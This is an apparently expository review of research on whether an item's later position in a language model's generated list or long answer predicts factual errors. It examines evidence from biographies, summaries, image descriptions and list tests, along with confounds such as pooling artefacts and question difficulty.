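# Position in a generated list as a predictor of factual errors

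## What the question is and how position is measured

The question is whether an item's position in a list written by a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, helps predict whether the item is wrong, and if so, why. These models mix false facts in with true ones, and in a long list the false ones may cluster towards the end. Suppose a user asks for 40 bird species that breed in Iceland, looks up the first five, finds them all right and trusts the other 35. That is reasonable if item 30 is about as likely to be right as item 3. But researchers have found that accuracy declines over the course of several kinds of long answer, and where it does, the five items the user checked are likely to be more accurate than the rest. Psychologists have studied a related question in people for much longer, by having them recall lists from memory.

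A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the request and everything written so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. The model writes item 1 of a list from the request alone, but by item 30 it is also working from 29 earlier items, some of which may be wrong and none of which it can go back and delete. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, and may sort through candidates there. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) leaves that reasoning out and counts positions only in the final answer, which suits the practical question because the final answer is what the user reads.

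A model may take the facts in a list from its training or from documents that the user or a search tool supplies, and the source makes a large difference to accuracy. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested nine models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten entries, with and without the Wikipedia page that held the answer. The page raised scores by 34 to 65 points out of 100. A position effect in summaries of a supplied document therefore need not carry over to lists that a model produces from training alone. By item 30 of a list of Icelandic birds, a model working from training may have run out of facts it learned well, while a supplied document would still be available.

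### Items, positions and precision

An *item* is one entry of a list, or one separately checkable fact in a longer answer. The definition includes facts in prose because ordinary prose often presents a series of facts without formatting them as a list. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split biographies into single facts and counted about 35 in the average biography written by ChatGPT at the time. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not, so a sentence is too coarse a unit. Items can be ambiguous even in a plain list. An entry in ListQA may give an award, its recipient and the result, which a scorer can count as one item or as three.

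*Factual precision* is the share of the stated items that are correct:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct items stated}}{\text{all items stated}}$$

Precision ignores whatever the model left out, so a short, safe list can score very well. Seah, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?*, had seven models list side effects for 21 patient profiles and compared the lists with a reference that clinicians wrote. One small model, Gemma-2-9B, reached a precision of 0.81 while naming only a quarter of the side effects in the reference.

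An item's *position* is its place in the order of output. *Absolute position* counts from the start: item 1, item 2, item 3. *From Single to Multi* (2024), a study of summaries in bullet points, uses this count. *Relative position* is a fraction of the whole, so that the ninth item stands at 0.9 in a list of ten and at 0.3 in a list of thirty. Amit and colleagues use relative position, as do Min and colleagues. The *position curve* is the share of items that are correct at each position. For absolute position $k$ it is

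$$A(k) = \frac{\text{correct items at position } k}{\text{lists with at least } k \text{ items}}$$

The denominator shrinks as $k$ grows, because short lists drop out, and this will cause trouble below.

Some researchers reduce the curve to a single number. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, divide each summary into five equal parts and subtract the score of the last part from the average of the other four. This number is convenient but doesn't show the curve's shape. Parts that score 80, 75, 70, 65 and 60 give a difference of 12.5 points, and so do four parts at 72.5 followed by one at 60. Accuracy falls steadily in the first case but drops only in the last part in the second.

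How to interpret position also depends on who decides the order. In a *model-chosen order*, the request doesn't fix the sequence, so the model may start with the items it is most likely to get right. In a *prompt-set order*, the request does fix it, as when a user asks five questions and wants the answers in turn. Most list requests leave the order open. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's annotators marked only 14.6% of their questions as needing a particular sequence. When the model chooses the order, position is confounded with difficulty, and a drop in accuracy down the list may reflect which items the model left for last more than how accuracy changes as a list grows. A prompt-set order removes the model's choice, but a chronological or ranked order can still run from easy items to hard ones, so only a random order separates position from difficulty.

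Fixed orders create their own scoring problem. In one of Amit and colleagues' tasks, the model copies out the colours in a passage in order, and each word is marked against the correct word at the same position. If the right answer is "red blue red green" and the model skips "blue", its only error is the omission, but its second and third words both count as wrong because everything after the gap has moved up one place. In a long list, one early omission could make the rest of the answer look inaccurate. Amit and colleagues also tried a scoring method that realigns the two sequences, and it changed the results on some tasks. A falling curve from position-by-position scoring needs that check before anyone reads it as a loss of accuracy.

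### Longer lists and later items

People often confuse two questions. One is whether longer lists are less accurate overall. The other is whether later items within a list are less accurate than earlier ones.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of the same 183 people at requested lengths from 100 to 500 words. Precision fell from about 94.5% for the shortest to 90.5% for the longest. Seah and colleagues found a much bigger effect when they told their models to list 20 to 30 side effects instead of leaving the number open. Precision dropped in all seven models, by between 0.09 and 0.52. The clinicians' reference has roughly 20 to 30 side effects for most of the profiles, so the request was reasonable. When the models could pick from the clinicians' own list, the same request lowered precision by no more than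 0.06 in five of the seven, which suggests that the difficulty is in finding more true items rather than in writing a longer list.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that models typically scored only 1 to 3 points lower on questions with four or more correct entries than on questions with exactly three. This is weaker evidence about length because the short and long lists answer different questions on different topics, and because the score also counts omissions, so it does not measure precision. Lists of up to ten entries are also rather short for testing the effect of length.

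None of these figures shows where in the list the errors are. Suppose a model is 95% accurate when it lists ten birds and 80% accurate when it lists forty. The first ten of the forty may still be 95% correct and the other thirty only 75%, for an average of 80%. Or all forty positions may be 80% correct, because asking for a long list lowers the model's accuracy throughout. The length effect is the same in both cases, but a user who checks only the first five items would tend to overestimate the list's accuracy in the first case and not in the second. There could also be a strong position effect with no length effect, if accuracy fell from 95% at the start of every list to 75% at the end, whatever the list's length.

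### Three candidate causes

Min and colleagues reported lower precision later in a biography. They suggested that facts common in the training data tend to come first, and that early errors lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues set out both of these hypotheses and a third, that the amount of preceding text itself has an effect. The three hypotheses lead to different predictions about what would happen if an experimenter shuffled the order in which the model had to give the items.

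- *Exhaustion* means running out of well-known items, so that later ones come from weaker knowledge or guesswork; after a shuffle the weak items would be wrong wherever they landed, and the average position curve would go flat.
- *Error propagation* means that an earlier error makes later errors more likely; after a shuffle the curve would still fall, and it would fall sooner in lists where a hard item happened to come early.
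- *Length burden* means a loss of accuracy caused by the amount of text already written, whether or not it is correct; after a shuffle the curve would keep falling, even in lists with no early mistakes.

The experimenter has to shuffle the items in the request, before the model writes anything, for instance by putting forty questions about forty birds in random order. Rearranging a finished list only moves the existing errors and can't show what produced them. However, the questions may include birds that the model would never have listed by itself, so overall accuracy may drop for reasons unrelated to position.

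A shuffle also separates exhaustion from the other two causes better than it separates those two from each other, because the curve keeps falling under both. To tell those two apart, an experimenter has to change whether the earlier text is correct while holding its length fixed, or change its length while holding its correctness fixed. All three causes can also operate at once.

A request can also call for more items than there are true answers. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave models the opening of a list that promised 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. Even a model with perfect knowledge would have to repeat itself or state something false from item 6 onwards if it kept going to 25. Ivgi and colleagues did this on purpose, to see what models do when they have nothing true left to add. A user who asks for 40 of something may do it by accident,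 and the resulting drop in the curve would reflect the request as much as the model.

### How pooling lists can create a false decline

A position curve can fall even when accuracy does not decline within any list. If fifty ten-item lists on famous topics are 95% correct at every position, and fifty thirty-item lists on obscure topics are 70% correct at every position, the combined accuracy is 82.5% for positions 1 to 10 and 70% for positions 11 to 30, because only the lists on obscure topics have more than ten items.

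| | Positions 1–10 | Positions 11–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty 10-item lists, famous topics | 95% | no items |
| Fifty 30-item lists, obscure topics | 70% | 70% |
| All lists pooled | 82.5% | 70% |

Position has no effect on accuracy within any of the hundred lists, but the pooled curve still drops by 12.5 points at item 11. At positions 1 to 10 both groups contribute equally, so the pooled accuracy is 82.5%, halfway between 95% and 70%. After position 10 only the obscure topics are left, and the pooled accuracy falls to 70%. A reader who saw only the pooled curve would wrongly conclude that accuracy falls late in a list.

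Pooling can also hide a real decline. Suppose half the lists have ten items and are 70% correct throughout, while the other half have thirty items and fall from 95% correct in the first ten positions to 85% in the rest. Pooled accuracy then rises from 82.5% in the first ten positions to 85% in the rest, even though accuracy falls within the longer lists. This is quite plausible when the model sets the list length, because it may write longer and more accurate lists on topics for which it has plenty of good material.

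This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data can vanish or reverse within the groups. Lerman (2017), in *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, shows it in data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Answers that users wrote later in a session seemed more likely to be accepted as the best answer. Among sessions with the same number of answers, the trend reversed, and each successive answer was less likely to be accepted. Users with long sessions wrote better answers from the start, and only they contributed answers at late positions. *Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit* (2016) reports the same structure in Reddit comments, where the first comment of a longer session was already longer on average and drew more responses. This suggests an easy way to check lists, by plotting a separate curve for each list length and comparing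 the curves at item 1. If they start at different heights, as they do in the table, pooling them is unsafe.

Lerman also recommends a shuffle test, which does use finished data. For lists, this would mean shuffling the items within each list, which removes any true link between position and accuracy, and then redrawing the pooled curve. Any decline that remains must come from the mix of lists. In the example above, shuffling would not change the curve, which would show that the 12.5-point drop is an artefact.

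An analyst can correct this in two ways. One is to subtract the accuracy of the early items from that of the late items within each list, then average the differences. The other is to compare only lists of equal length, as Lerman does with sessions. Both give a difference of zero in the worked example. Using relative position also helps, because every list then contributes to every part of the curve, and the curve for the example is flat. But it lines up item 10 of a short list with item 30 of a long one, so a decline that starts only after item 15 would look weaker than it is.

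Sorting lists by length works less well when the model chose the length, since it may have stopped at ten items because it had no good eleventh. A better method is to ask for the same number of items on every topic, check that at least that many exist, and compare early with late items within each list.

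## Where errors fall in long answers

The simplest way to look for a position effect is to let a model write freely and then check where the factual errors fall. Researchers have done this with biographies that models write from training, summaries of supplied documents and descriptions of images. Accuracy usually falls towards the end in all three, though a few models hardly show the effect, and the method of checking may account for part of the drop. The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the drop may differ in size in current models.

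### Biographies written from training

The best-known early result is from Min and colleagues (2023), who found that the later part of a generated biography was significantly less precise than the earlier part in all three systems they tested. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. PerplexityAI searched the web first, while the other two wrote from training. Paid annotators checked every fact against English Wikipedia. Two annotators separately checked a tenth of the data and agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the system. Overall precision, the share of facts that Wikipedia supported, was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI.

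Min and colleagues gave two reasons why errors are more common later in a long answer. Common facts come first, and early errors lead to later ones. As an example of the first reason, a biography tends to open with nationality and profession, which many web pages repeat, while a minor award mentioned further down may appear on only one or two.

The second reason is partly the scoring method. Annotators could label a fact irrelevant, for instance when it depended on an earlier false claim, and irrelevant facts count against precision. If a model invents a film role and then describes the film, the description also lowers the score. Such follow-on facts always come after the error they depend on, so they lower the later part of the curve. In ChatGPT's biographies, about 10% of facts were irrelevant and 32% were unsupported.

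In *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024) plotted unsupported and irrelevant facts separately for the same ChatGPT biographies. Unsupported facts also became more common in later sentences, so irrelevant facts don't account for the whole decline.

Tu and colleagues then collected biographies from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and two Mistral models. They checked 100 biographies per model with an automated version of Min and colleagues' procedure. The models were generally most accurate at the start of a biography. Comparisons between models are unreliable because Claude 3 Opus declined to write 42% of the biographies, while one Mistral model declined only 0.4%. The models that declined more often probably wrote about better-known people.

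In the two Mistral models, precision hardly changed with position, but the number of unsupported claims rose clearly towards the end. Tu and colleagues count this as a sign of the same weakness. It matters much less to a user who wonders about one particular item. If precision stays level while unsupported claims increase, supported claims must increase too, so the later parts contain more claims overall. A claim from the end is then hardly more likely to be wrong than one from the beginning.

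Both teams used relative position, so the decline is mostly not the pooling artefact, in which short answers drop out of the later positions. Tu and colleagues, for example, placed the third of six sentences at 50% and then grouped sentences into fifths, so every biography reaches the last fifth. However, the first sentence of a four-sentence biography stands at 25%, which leaves that biography out of the first fifth. If short biographies are mostly about obscure people, the first fifth will look slightly more accurate than it should. This probably matters little, because ChatGPT's biographies averaged about eight sentences.

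Using Wikipedia to check facts is a bigger worry, because the automatic checker looks only at the subject's own page. Zhao and colleagues cite a biography of Lanny Flaherty that correctly names Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's page doesn't mention this, so the checker marks it as an error. When Zhao and colleagues compared the automatic method with human judges who could search the whole web, the two agreed on only 70% of facts.

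Human annotators who rely on Wikipedia have the same problem, but to a lesser degree. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about little-known people and found that three were true. Obscure details are more likely to be missing from Wikipedia, and they probably tend to come late in an answer. Some of the late statements marked as errors may therefore be true but unconfirmed. Three in thirty is too few to explain the decline in accuracy in the human-checked biographies. The automatic results are more vulnerable to this problem, although Tu and colleagues found that the automatic curve had much the same shape as the human one.

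### Biographies written with search

PerplexityAI's precision fell toward the end of its answers even though it had search. Search should help most there if late facts are wrong only because the model has run out of things it knows. Tu and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by giving GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro Wikipedia passages about each person. Both models made far fewer unsupported claims, but the number still rose in the later parts.

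Tu and colleagues think error propagation is the likely reason, but their result doesn't show this. The passages may have covered the main facts of a life and left gaps in the details, which the model then filled from what it learned in training. They also report the result as a count of unsupported claims, which can rise just because the later parts contain more claims.

Search also changes the kinds of errors that appear. Min and colleagues sorted 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI by type. A third contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence in a word or a number. For example, the system called a baseball player "Pitcher of the Year" when Wikipedia said he was pitcher of the week. Another 23% were claims that a reader could reject only after reading the whole page, and 17% were matters of opinion, often copied from Wikipedia. Slips like the pitcher's award look more like copying errors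 than the result of a model running out of knowledge, and copying errors can occur at any position.

PerplexityAI included citations in 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so citations did not help identify errors. Its biographies were about ten sentences long, which makes them a poor guide to research reports of many pages. Neither team tested reference lists, in which a model might invent later citations more often than earlier ones.

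### Position within a sentence

The pattern is much steeper within single sentences. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) traced each true or false fact in 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues' annotators had checked back to the words that expressed it. GPT-4o did the initial matching, and the researchers corrected it by hand. In the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date was right and the town was wrong, so only "Ramos Mejia" counts as an error. Across the biographies, 9% of the first six words of a sentence were wrong, compared with 25% of the words in the middle and 36% of the last six.

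This pattern is weak evidence about later items in a list, because position is counted from the start of each sentence. Grammar also explains much of the pattern. English sentences usually open with words like "he", which Yeh and colleagues count as correct, and put new information such as dates and places near the end. The error rate was 36.2% for numbers and 11.7% for prepositions and similar words. A fair test of position would compare words of the same type, such as dates near the start of a sentence with dates near the end.

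The finding could still matter for lists whose entries have several parts. In an entry that gives a name, then a year, then an achievement, the name may be right and the rest wrong, and a checker who only confirms that the person exists would miss the errors.

These figures also come from the same ChatGPT biographies as Min and colleagues' original result and Tu and colleagues' first analysis. The three analyses agree partly because they share data, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

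### Summaries of a supplied document

Yang and colleagues studied summarisation, where the model has the source text available. Four models summarised Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, once in 100 to 200 words and once at up to 30% of the article's length. One language model then split each summary into facts, and a second model scored how strongly the article supports each fact, from 0 to 1, with no human checking. The scores therefore measure the degree of support, not the share of facts that are correct.

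The table averages their results over the eight article lengths. Each number is the drop, on a 100-point scale, from the first four fifths of the summary to the last fifth.

| Model | Drop in short summaries | Drop in long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.8 | 0.7 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem gets worse in long summaries. On these averages, that is true of Llama and Qwen, but GPT-4o mini's drop was slightly smaller in long summaries, and Mistral's almost disappeared.

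The long summaries were also shorter than requested. For 7,000-token articles, Yang and colleagues asked for 1,400 to 1,750 words, but the four models averaged between 751 and 925. They also excluded the many long outputs that repeated whole sentences or paragraphs. This made the comparison cleaner but removed some of the worst long summaries, so the drop in everyday use could be larger.

Article length seems to matter less. Yang and colleagues report a similar decline for short and long articles, though the individual results are noisy. In short summaries, Llama's drop was 3 points for the shortest articles and nearly 13 for the longest, while Qwen's was 6.5 points for the shortest and 4.25 for the longest. The drop also occurs outside Wikipedia, with Llama showing one at every article length on scientific papers, medical papers and government reports.

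Similar drops can come from quite different curves. The average scores for GPT-4o mini's long summaries fall steadily, from about 75 in the first fifth to 71, 69, 67 and finally 62. Llama's are 73, 76, 73, 74 and then 66, so nearly all of the decline is in the last fifth. The paper prints the steadily falling series under Llama's name in one table and under GPT-4o mini's in another, so it isn't certain which model produced which curve. A reader could trust the fourth fifth about as much as the first if the decline comes at the end, but not if it is steady.

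Pooling can't produce these drops, because every summary contributes to all five parts. The automatic judge is a more serious concern, because it compares each fact with one piece of the source at a time and keeps the best match. Summaries often end with a general statement, such as that a policy had mixed results. That may be a fair reading of the whole article even if it doesn't follow from any one sentence, and the judge would tend to mark it down.

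Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by running the same judge on news summaries written by people. Those scores dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end, while scores for Llama's summaries fell below 60, so the judge doesn't penalise every ending. But people's news summaries may have fewer general closing statements than models' summaries, in which case the judge could still exaggerate the drop.

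### Why summaries point to a different cause

A model that summarises an article, unlike one that writes from training, still has its facts available at the end. An article of 8,000 tokens has roughly 6,000 words, and a 150-word summary uses only a small part of them. Support for the model's statements still drops by the end of these short summaries, so running out of true material is an unlikely explanation.

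Length burden doesn't fit very well either, since 150 words is not much text and the drop was larger in short summaries than in long ones for two of the four models. That leaves error propagation, or something particular to endings, such as the general closing statements that models like to write. If endings are the problem, the pattern may not carry over to lists, because item 40 in a list of birds is usually another bird rather than a closing statement.

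Yang and colleagues favour an explanation based on attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. They argue that as a summary grows, models put more weight on their own text and less on the article. They saw this shift in Llama, whose summaries got worse at the end, but not in Mistral, whose long summaries mostly didn't. Comparing two models gives only weak evidence, because Llama and Mistral differ in many other ways.

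In this test, the last fifth of Llama's summaries of 7,000-token articles scored 64, about 10 points below the rest. When Llama summarised the article in separate chunks and then merged the results, the last fifth rose to 75 and the drop shrank to 2 points. Another attempted fix, AdaCAD, adjusts the choice of each token so that the model relies more on the supplied text where that text conflicts with its training. It raised the average for the first four fifths from 74 to 80 but left the last fifth at 64. If Llama's endings were weak only because the model relied on its training over the article, AdaCAD should have improved them too.

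### Invented objects in image descriptions

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, have a similar problem when they describe a picture. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, located every object that a model mentioned but the picture did not contain, and divided its position in the description by the description's length. The invented objects clustered towards the end, both for 5,000 images from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, and for two other image collections that people checked by hand. Because position is measured relative to length, the cluster can't be explained by long descriptions having more late positions.

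In the late part of the descriptions, between 23% and 44% of the objects were invented, depending on which of six models wrote them. These figures cover only late objects, so they don't show how much the rate rose. Invented objects could also cluster near the end because descriptions mention more objects of every kind there. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) plotted real and invented objects separately in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* and found that invented ones became much more frequent later on.

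Zhou and colleagues found that invented objects cluster late in short captions too, and they warn that joining several short descriptions may not produce a better long one. Their finding concerns where invented objects appear, so longer descriptions could still contain more of them overall. *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that invented content from one model, mPLUG-Owl, rose from 33.1% to 37.0% as the length limit increased from 128 to 1,024. Two thirds of that rise came with the first doubling of the limit. When the researchers read some of the longest answers, they found a concise and mostly sound opening, followed by what they call "a divergence of imagination".

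Errors near the end of a long answer can be bland. *Exploring the Distinctiveness and Fidelity of the Descriptions* (2024) gives examples from the ends of image descriptions, such as "There is a blue sky" for pictures without one. The model seems to have run out of things to describe and added something that is true of many photographs.

The effect of length also depends on training. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a model with extra training to reduce invented content made fewer errors at 80% of the maximum length than the original model made at 40%.

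Researchers disagree about the cause. Zhou and colleagues suggest that early mistakes and uncertainties build up and lead the model away from the picture. Zheng and colleagues think that the model runs short of things it can recognise and invents more to complete the description. They tested this on 500 pictures with three models. In one test, they cropped each picture to about the central third of its area so that it held fewer objects. In the other, they included two sentences of description in the request and asked for other details. Invented objects appeared earlier in both tests, and earlier still when the request included more sentences of description.

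The cropping test is more informative than the test that adds sentences. Added sentences use up things to describe, but they also give the model more text to work from, and either effect could shift the errors. Cropping removes things to describe without adding text. If the amount of text already written were the main cause, errors in the cropped pictures should have stayed where they were, but they shifted. This is good evidence for a kind of exhaustion in which the model runs out of objects it can recognise, even though it can see the whole picture throughout.

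Zheng and colleagues also had models describe each picture in response to five different requests. On average, only 30% of the objects a model invented appeared in just one of the five descriptions. The same false objects kept returning even though the preceding text differed each time, so they don't appear to result from one early error leading to others.

### Late facts are often the harder ones

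The model determines the order of facts in a biography it generates, so the effects of position and difficulty are hard to tell apart. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in training data to 16% for those who appear least often. Obscurity alone can therefore make a large difference to precision.

One way to separate the two is to ask about each fact by itself, and Tu and colleagues came close to doing this. They turned each claim from a biography into a question with a proposed answer, then asked the model that wrote the claim whether the answer was true, false or "none of the above". GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus marked only about 50% of their own correct claims as true.

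That low figure depends partly on the third option, "none of the above". ChatGPT accepted many correct claims when it could answer only true or false, but not when this option was available. These changes of answer were more common for claims from late in the biography. Each claim was tested without the biography, so neither earlier errors nor the amount of earlier text could be responsible. This suggests that ChatGPT had learned the late facts less well to begin with, as exhaustion predicts. But late claims may also turn into vaguer questions, such as "Which film did she appear in?", where "none of the above" is a sensible reply because there are many right answers. Results from several of the newer models support exhaustion less, since acceptance changed little with position.

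Tu and colleagues also connect these answers to accuracy with a formula. Let $F$ be factual precision, $K$ the share of supported claims that the model judges true, and $U$ the share of unsupported claims that it judges false. If the model judges as many claims true as really are true, then

$$F = KF + (1-U)(1-F), \qquad \text{so} \qquad F = \frac{1-U}{2-K-U}$$

The formula closely matched ChatGPT's human-checked precision across positions. It doesn't explain the decline, though, because it only gives what precision must be if the assumption holds. The assumption also has odd consequences. For a given $K$, the formula gives a lower precision to a model that is better at spotting its own errors, and with $K$ at 50% it can't give any model a precision above 67%.

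Asking about facts one at a time would be more useful if researchers compared those answers directly with the ones in the biography. If the model gets a late fact wrong in both, the fact was probably too hard for it anywhere. If it gets the fact wrong only in the biography, something about the biography caused the error. Researchers can't make this comparison from finished biographies alone, because each fact usually appears in them only once, where the model put it.

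## Tests in which a model must list many items

In a list test, researchers choose the questions and have the correct answers in advance. They can ask for a set number of items, fix the order, or ask the same question both alone and as part of a list. No such test has yet isolated the effect of position, but the tests show what models write when they have no true answers left. They also suggest that accuracy in short lists depends much more on the question than on an item's position.

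### Asking for more items than exist

Ivgi and colleagues wrote 95 questions about well-known topics, including the one about the colours of the Olympic rings. Each question has at most 15 correct answers, all short and very common on the web, but each prompt opened a list of 25 items. The researchers marked each item as correct, invented or repeated. Only an item's first appearance can count as correct or invented, so a second "blue" is a repeat even though blue is a right answer.

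With five true answers and 25 slots, precision can't exceed 5/25, or 20%. If the model gives the five true colours first, the position curve is a step:

$$A(k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for } 1 \le k \le 5 \\ 0 & \text{for } 6 \le k \le 25 \end{cases}$$

If the model scattered the same five colours at random through the list, precision would still be 20%, but the curve would on average be flat at 20%. Low precision therefore doesn't show whether the errors come late.

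The step in accuracy becomes a slope when researchers average over questions with different numbers of correct answers. Suppose a third of the questions have five correct answers, a third have ten and a third have fifteen. A model that listed every correct answer first and then filled the rest of its 25 slots with wrong ones would be 100% accurate at positions 1 to 5, 67% at positions 6 to 10, 33% at positions 11 to 15 and 0% after that. This decline occurs only because the model must list more items than there are correct answers.

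The curve also doesn't show what kind of errors the model makes. One model might list the five colours and then write "red" twenty more times. Another might follow them with purple, orange and eighteen other colours. Both lists have the same curve, but a reader would notice the repetition in the first immediately and might have to look up the items in the second.

The models in the test made both kinds of error, usually in the same order. Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), almost always gave correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats. Ivgi and colleagues found this order in the other models they examined too. To check that it wasn't chance, they labelled repeats 1, inventions 2 and correct items 3, and computed a score for each list:

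$$\text{ShiftScore} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \mathbb{1}\left[f_{i+1} \ge f_i\right]$$

Here $f_i$ is the label of item $i$, and the term in the sum is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For every combination of model and question set, the scores differed from those of a random order far more than chance would explain.

The inequality should probably point the other way, since the labels fall from 3 to 1 down the list. Even with that correction, the score mostly measures whether items of the same kind are grouped together. For a list with 5 correct, 10 invented and 10 repeated items, a random order scores about 0.67 on average, and the order that Ivgi and colleagues describe scores 1. But a list with the invented items first, then the correct ones, then the repeats still scores 0.96. The plots of individual lists are therefore better evidence for Ivgi and colleagues' order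 than the statistical test is.

The scoring also produces some of the order, since the first item can't be a repeat and a model has more to repeat as the list grows. The finding that correct items come before invented ones is more informative, because nothing in the scoring requires it. Exhaustion would explain it, but so would error propagation and length burden, since all three make early items more accurate than late ones.

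### Model size, training and settings

Larger models repeated themselves less and gave more correct answers, but also more invented ones. Similarly, an early version of Pythia-6.9B from during training mostly repeated itself, while later versions gave more correct answers and more false ones.

Models also invented items when the prompt didn't ask for 25. Ivgi and colleagues removed the number, so that the prompt only began a list of the colours in the rings. With this prompt, the larger Pythia models repeated fewer items than the smaller ones (9.7 per list, compared with 16.4) but invented more (6.2, compared with 2.9). Most of these models were not trained to follow instructions, so they continue the text and have not been taught to end a list when it is complete.

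Another test used questions with no true answers. The researchers replaced the names in questions about real people and works with made-up ones, asking, for example, for 25 manga by Haru Tanemura. The share of invented items rose from about 15% in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, and none of the models declined to answer. Every item in such a list is wrong, so accuracy is zero at every position. Errors can gather at the end of a list only if the model has correct items to put first.

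Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, also led to fewer repeated items and more invented ones on average. The exception was Llama 3 70B, which often stopped early or changed the subject. It gave fewer items of every kind, but the share that were false was about the same as before tuning.

Temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one, had a similar effect. At higher temperatures, Pythia-12B repeated itself less, made up more answers and gave fewer correct ones. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that sampling sometimes skips a correct answer that the model only slightly favours. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 51%, a model that always picks the most probable token will write it, but a model that samples will miss it about half the time.

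The researchers then tried to get the models to stop listing when they ran out of true answers. They showed the untuned models three easy lists, each of which ended after the true answers and was followed by a new topic. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 often followed the example. Pythia and OLMo, another open family, hardly did, and still invented more than seven items per list on average. The researchers told the tuned models to give only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more, but nearly all of them invented more items than without the instruction.

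Current models are far stronger than any of these, and there seems to be no published repeat of the 25-item test on models from 2025 or 2026. Some newer models instead give too few items. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran asked for lists of three to ten items and counted the answers that had only one or two. The share of such answers was higher after instruction tuning, rising from 3.6% to 29.0% for Gemma 4 31B and from 10.2% to 20.2% for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the untuned models also saw five worked examples. Letting the tuned models reason before answering cut the shares to 11.8% for Gemma and 0.7% for Qwen.

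A model that stops when it runs out of good answers omits items instead of inventing them. Precision doesn't count omissions, so the model's precision could stay level across list positions even though its knowledge ran out just as early as that of a model that kept going.

### Five questions in a fixed order

In those list tests the model mostly chose its own order. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) instead fixed the order in the request. They took 600 topics from Wikipedia, half from the most-viewed pages in their sample and half from the least-viewed. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five factual questions for each topic, and the researchers checked them by hand. Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters then answered each topic's five questions, both together in one long request and one at a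 time.

In the long request, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth, or about five points per question. This is a steep drop over only five questions, and if position alone caused it, accuracy would be very low by the end of a forty-item list.

However, the order of the questions was fixed rather than randomized. The model that wrote them had access to the whole article, and its instructions didn't require equal difficulty or a shuffled order. It may have started with the main facts and moved on to details, in which case the fifth questions would be harder in any position.

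The researchers already have the data to check whether question difficulty contributes to the drop in accuracy, because every model also answered each of the 3,000 questions separately. They don't report those results by position in the sequence. If accuracy on the separate questions also falls from the first position to the fifth, difficulty accounts for at least part of the drop.

If all five questions were equally hard and the first lost nothing by being in the long request, accuracy on the separate questions would be about 51% throughout. Accuracy in the long request, falling steadily to 30.1%, would average about 41%, or about ten points lower. A much smaller gap would suggest that the later questions are harder in themselves. According to ul Islam and colleagues, nearly all the models did better on separate questions, and most scored between 30% and 50% in both formats, but that range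 is too wide to show whether the gap is close to ten points.

Their design compares a fact in a longer answer with the same fact alone, which the biography studies did not do. For 73% to 78% of the facts, the longer answer made no difference to whether a model was right. The model was either right both times or, more often, wrong both times. For the rest, the model was usually right when it answered the question alone and wrong in the longer answer. Something about the long request does cause errors, but these could fall on any of the five questions.

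The researchers also switched off parts of four of the smaller models, one at a time, to find out which parts each answer depended on. When a model was right both times, its two answers relied on more similar parts than when it was right only once. A simple classifier could use this similarity to tell the two cases apart more than three quarters of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. The researchers didn't compare early questions with late ones, so the result is weak evidence about position. We would also expect a right answer and a wrong one to rely on somewhat different parts, because they contain different words.

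### What else could lower the later answers

The long request also words the questions differently. In ul Islam and colleagues' example about the Punic Wars, the fourth question asks for the famous Carthaginian general and the fifth asks what "he" crossed Italy with. The fifth question names Hannibal when it is asked alone. A model that gets the fourth question wrong in the long request may then answer the fifth about the wrong man. That would be error propagation, but it would come from how the questions depend on each other, and it wouldn't arise in a list of birds, where each entry stands alone.

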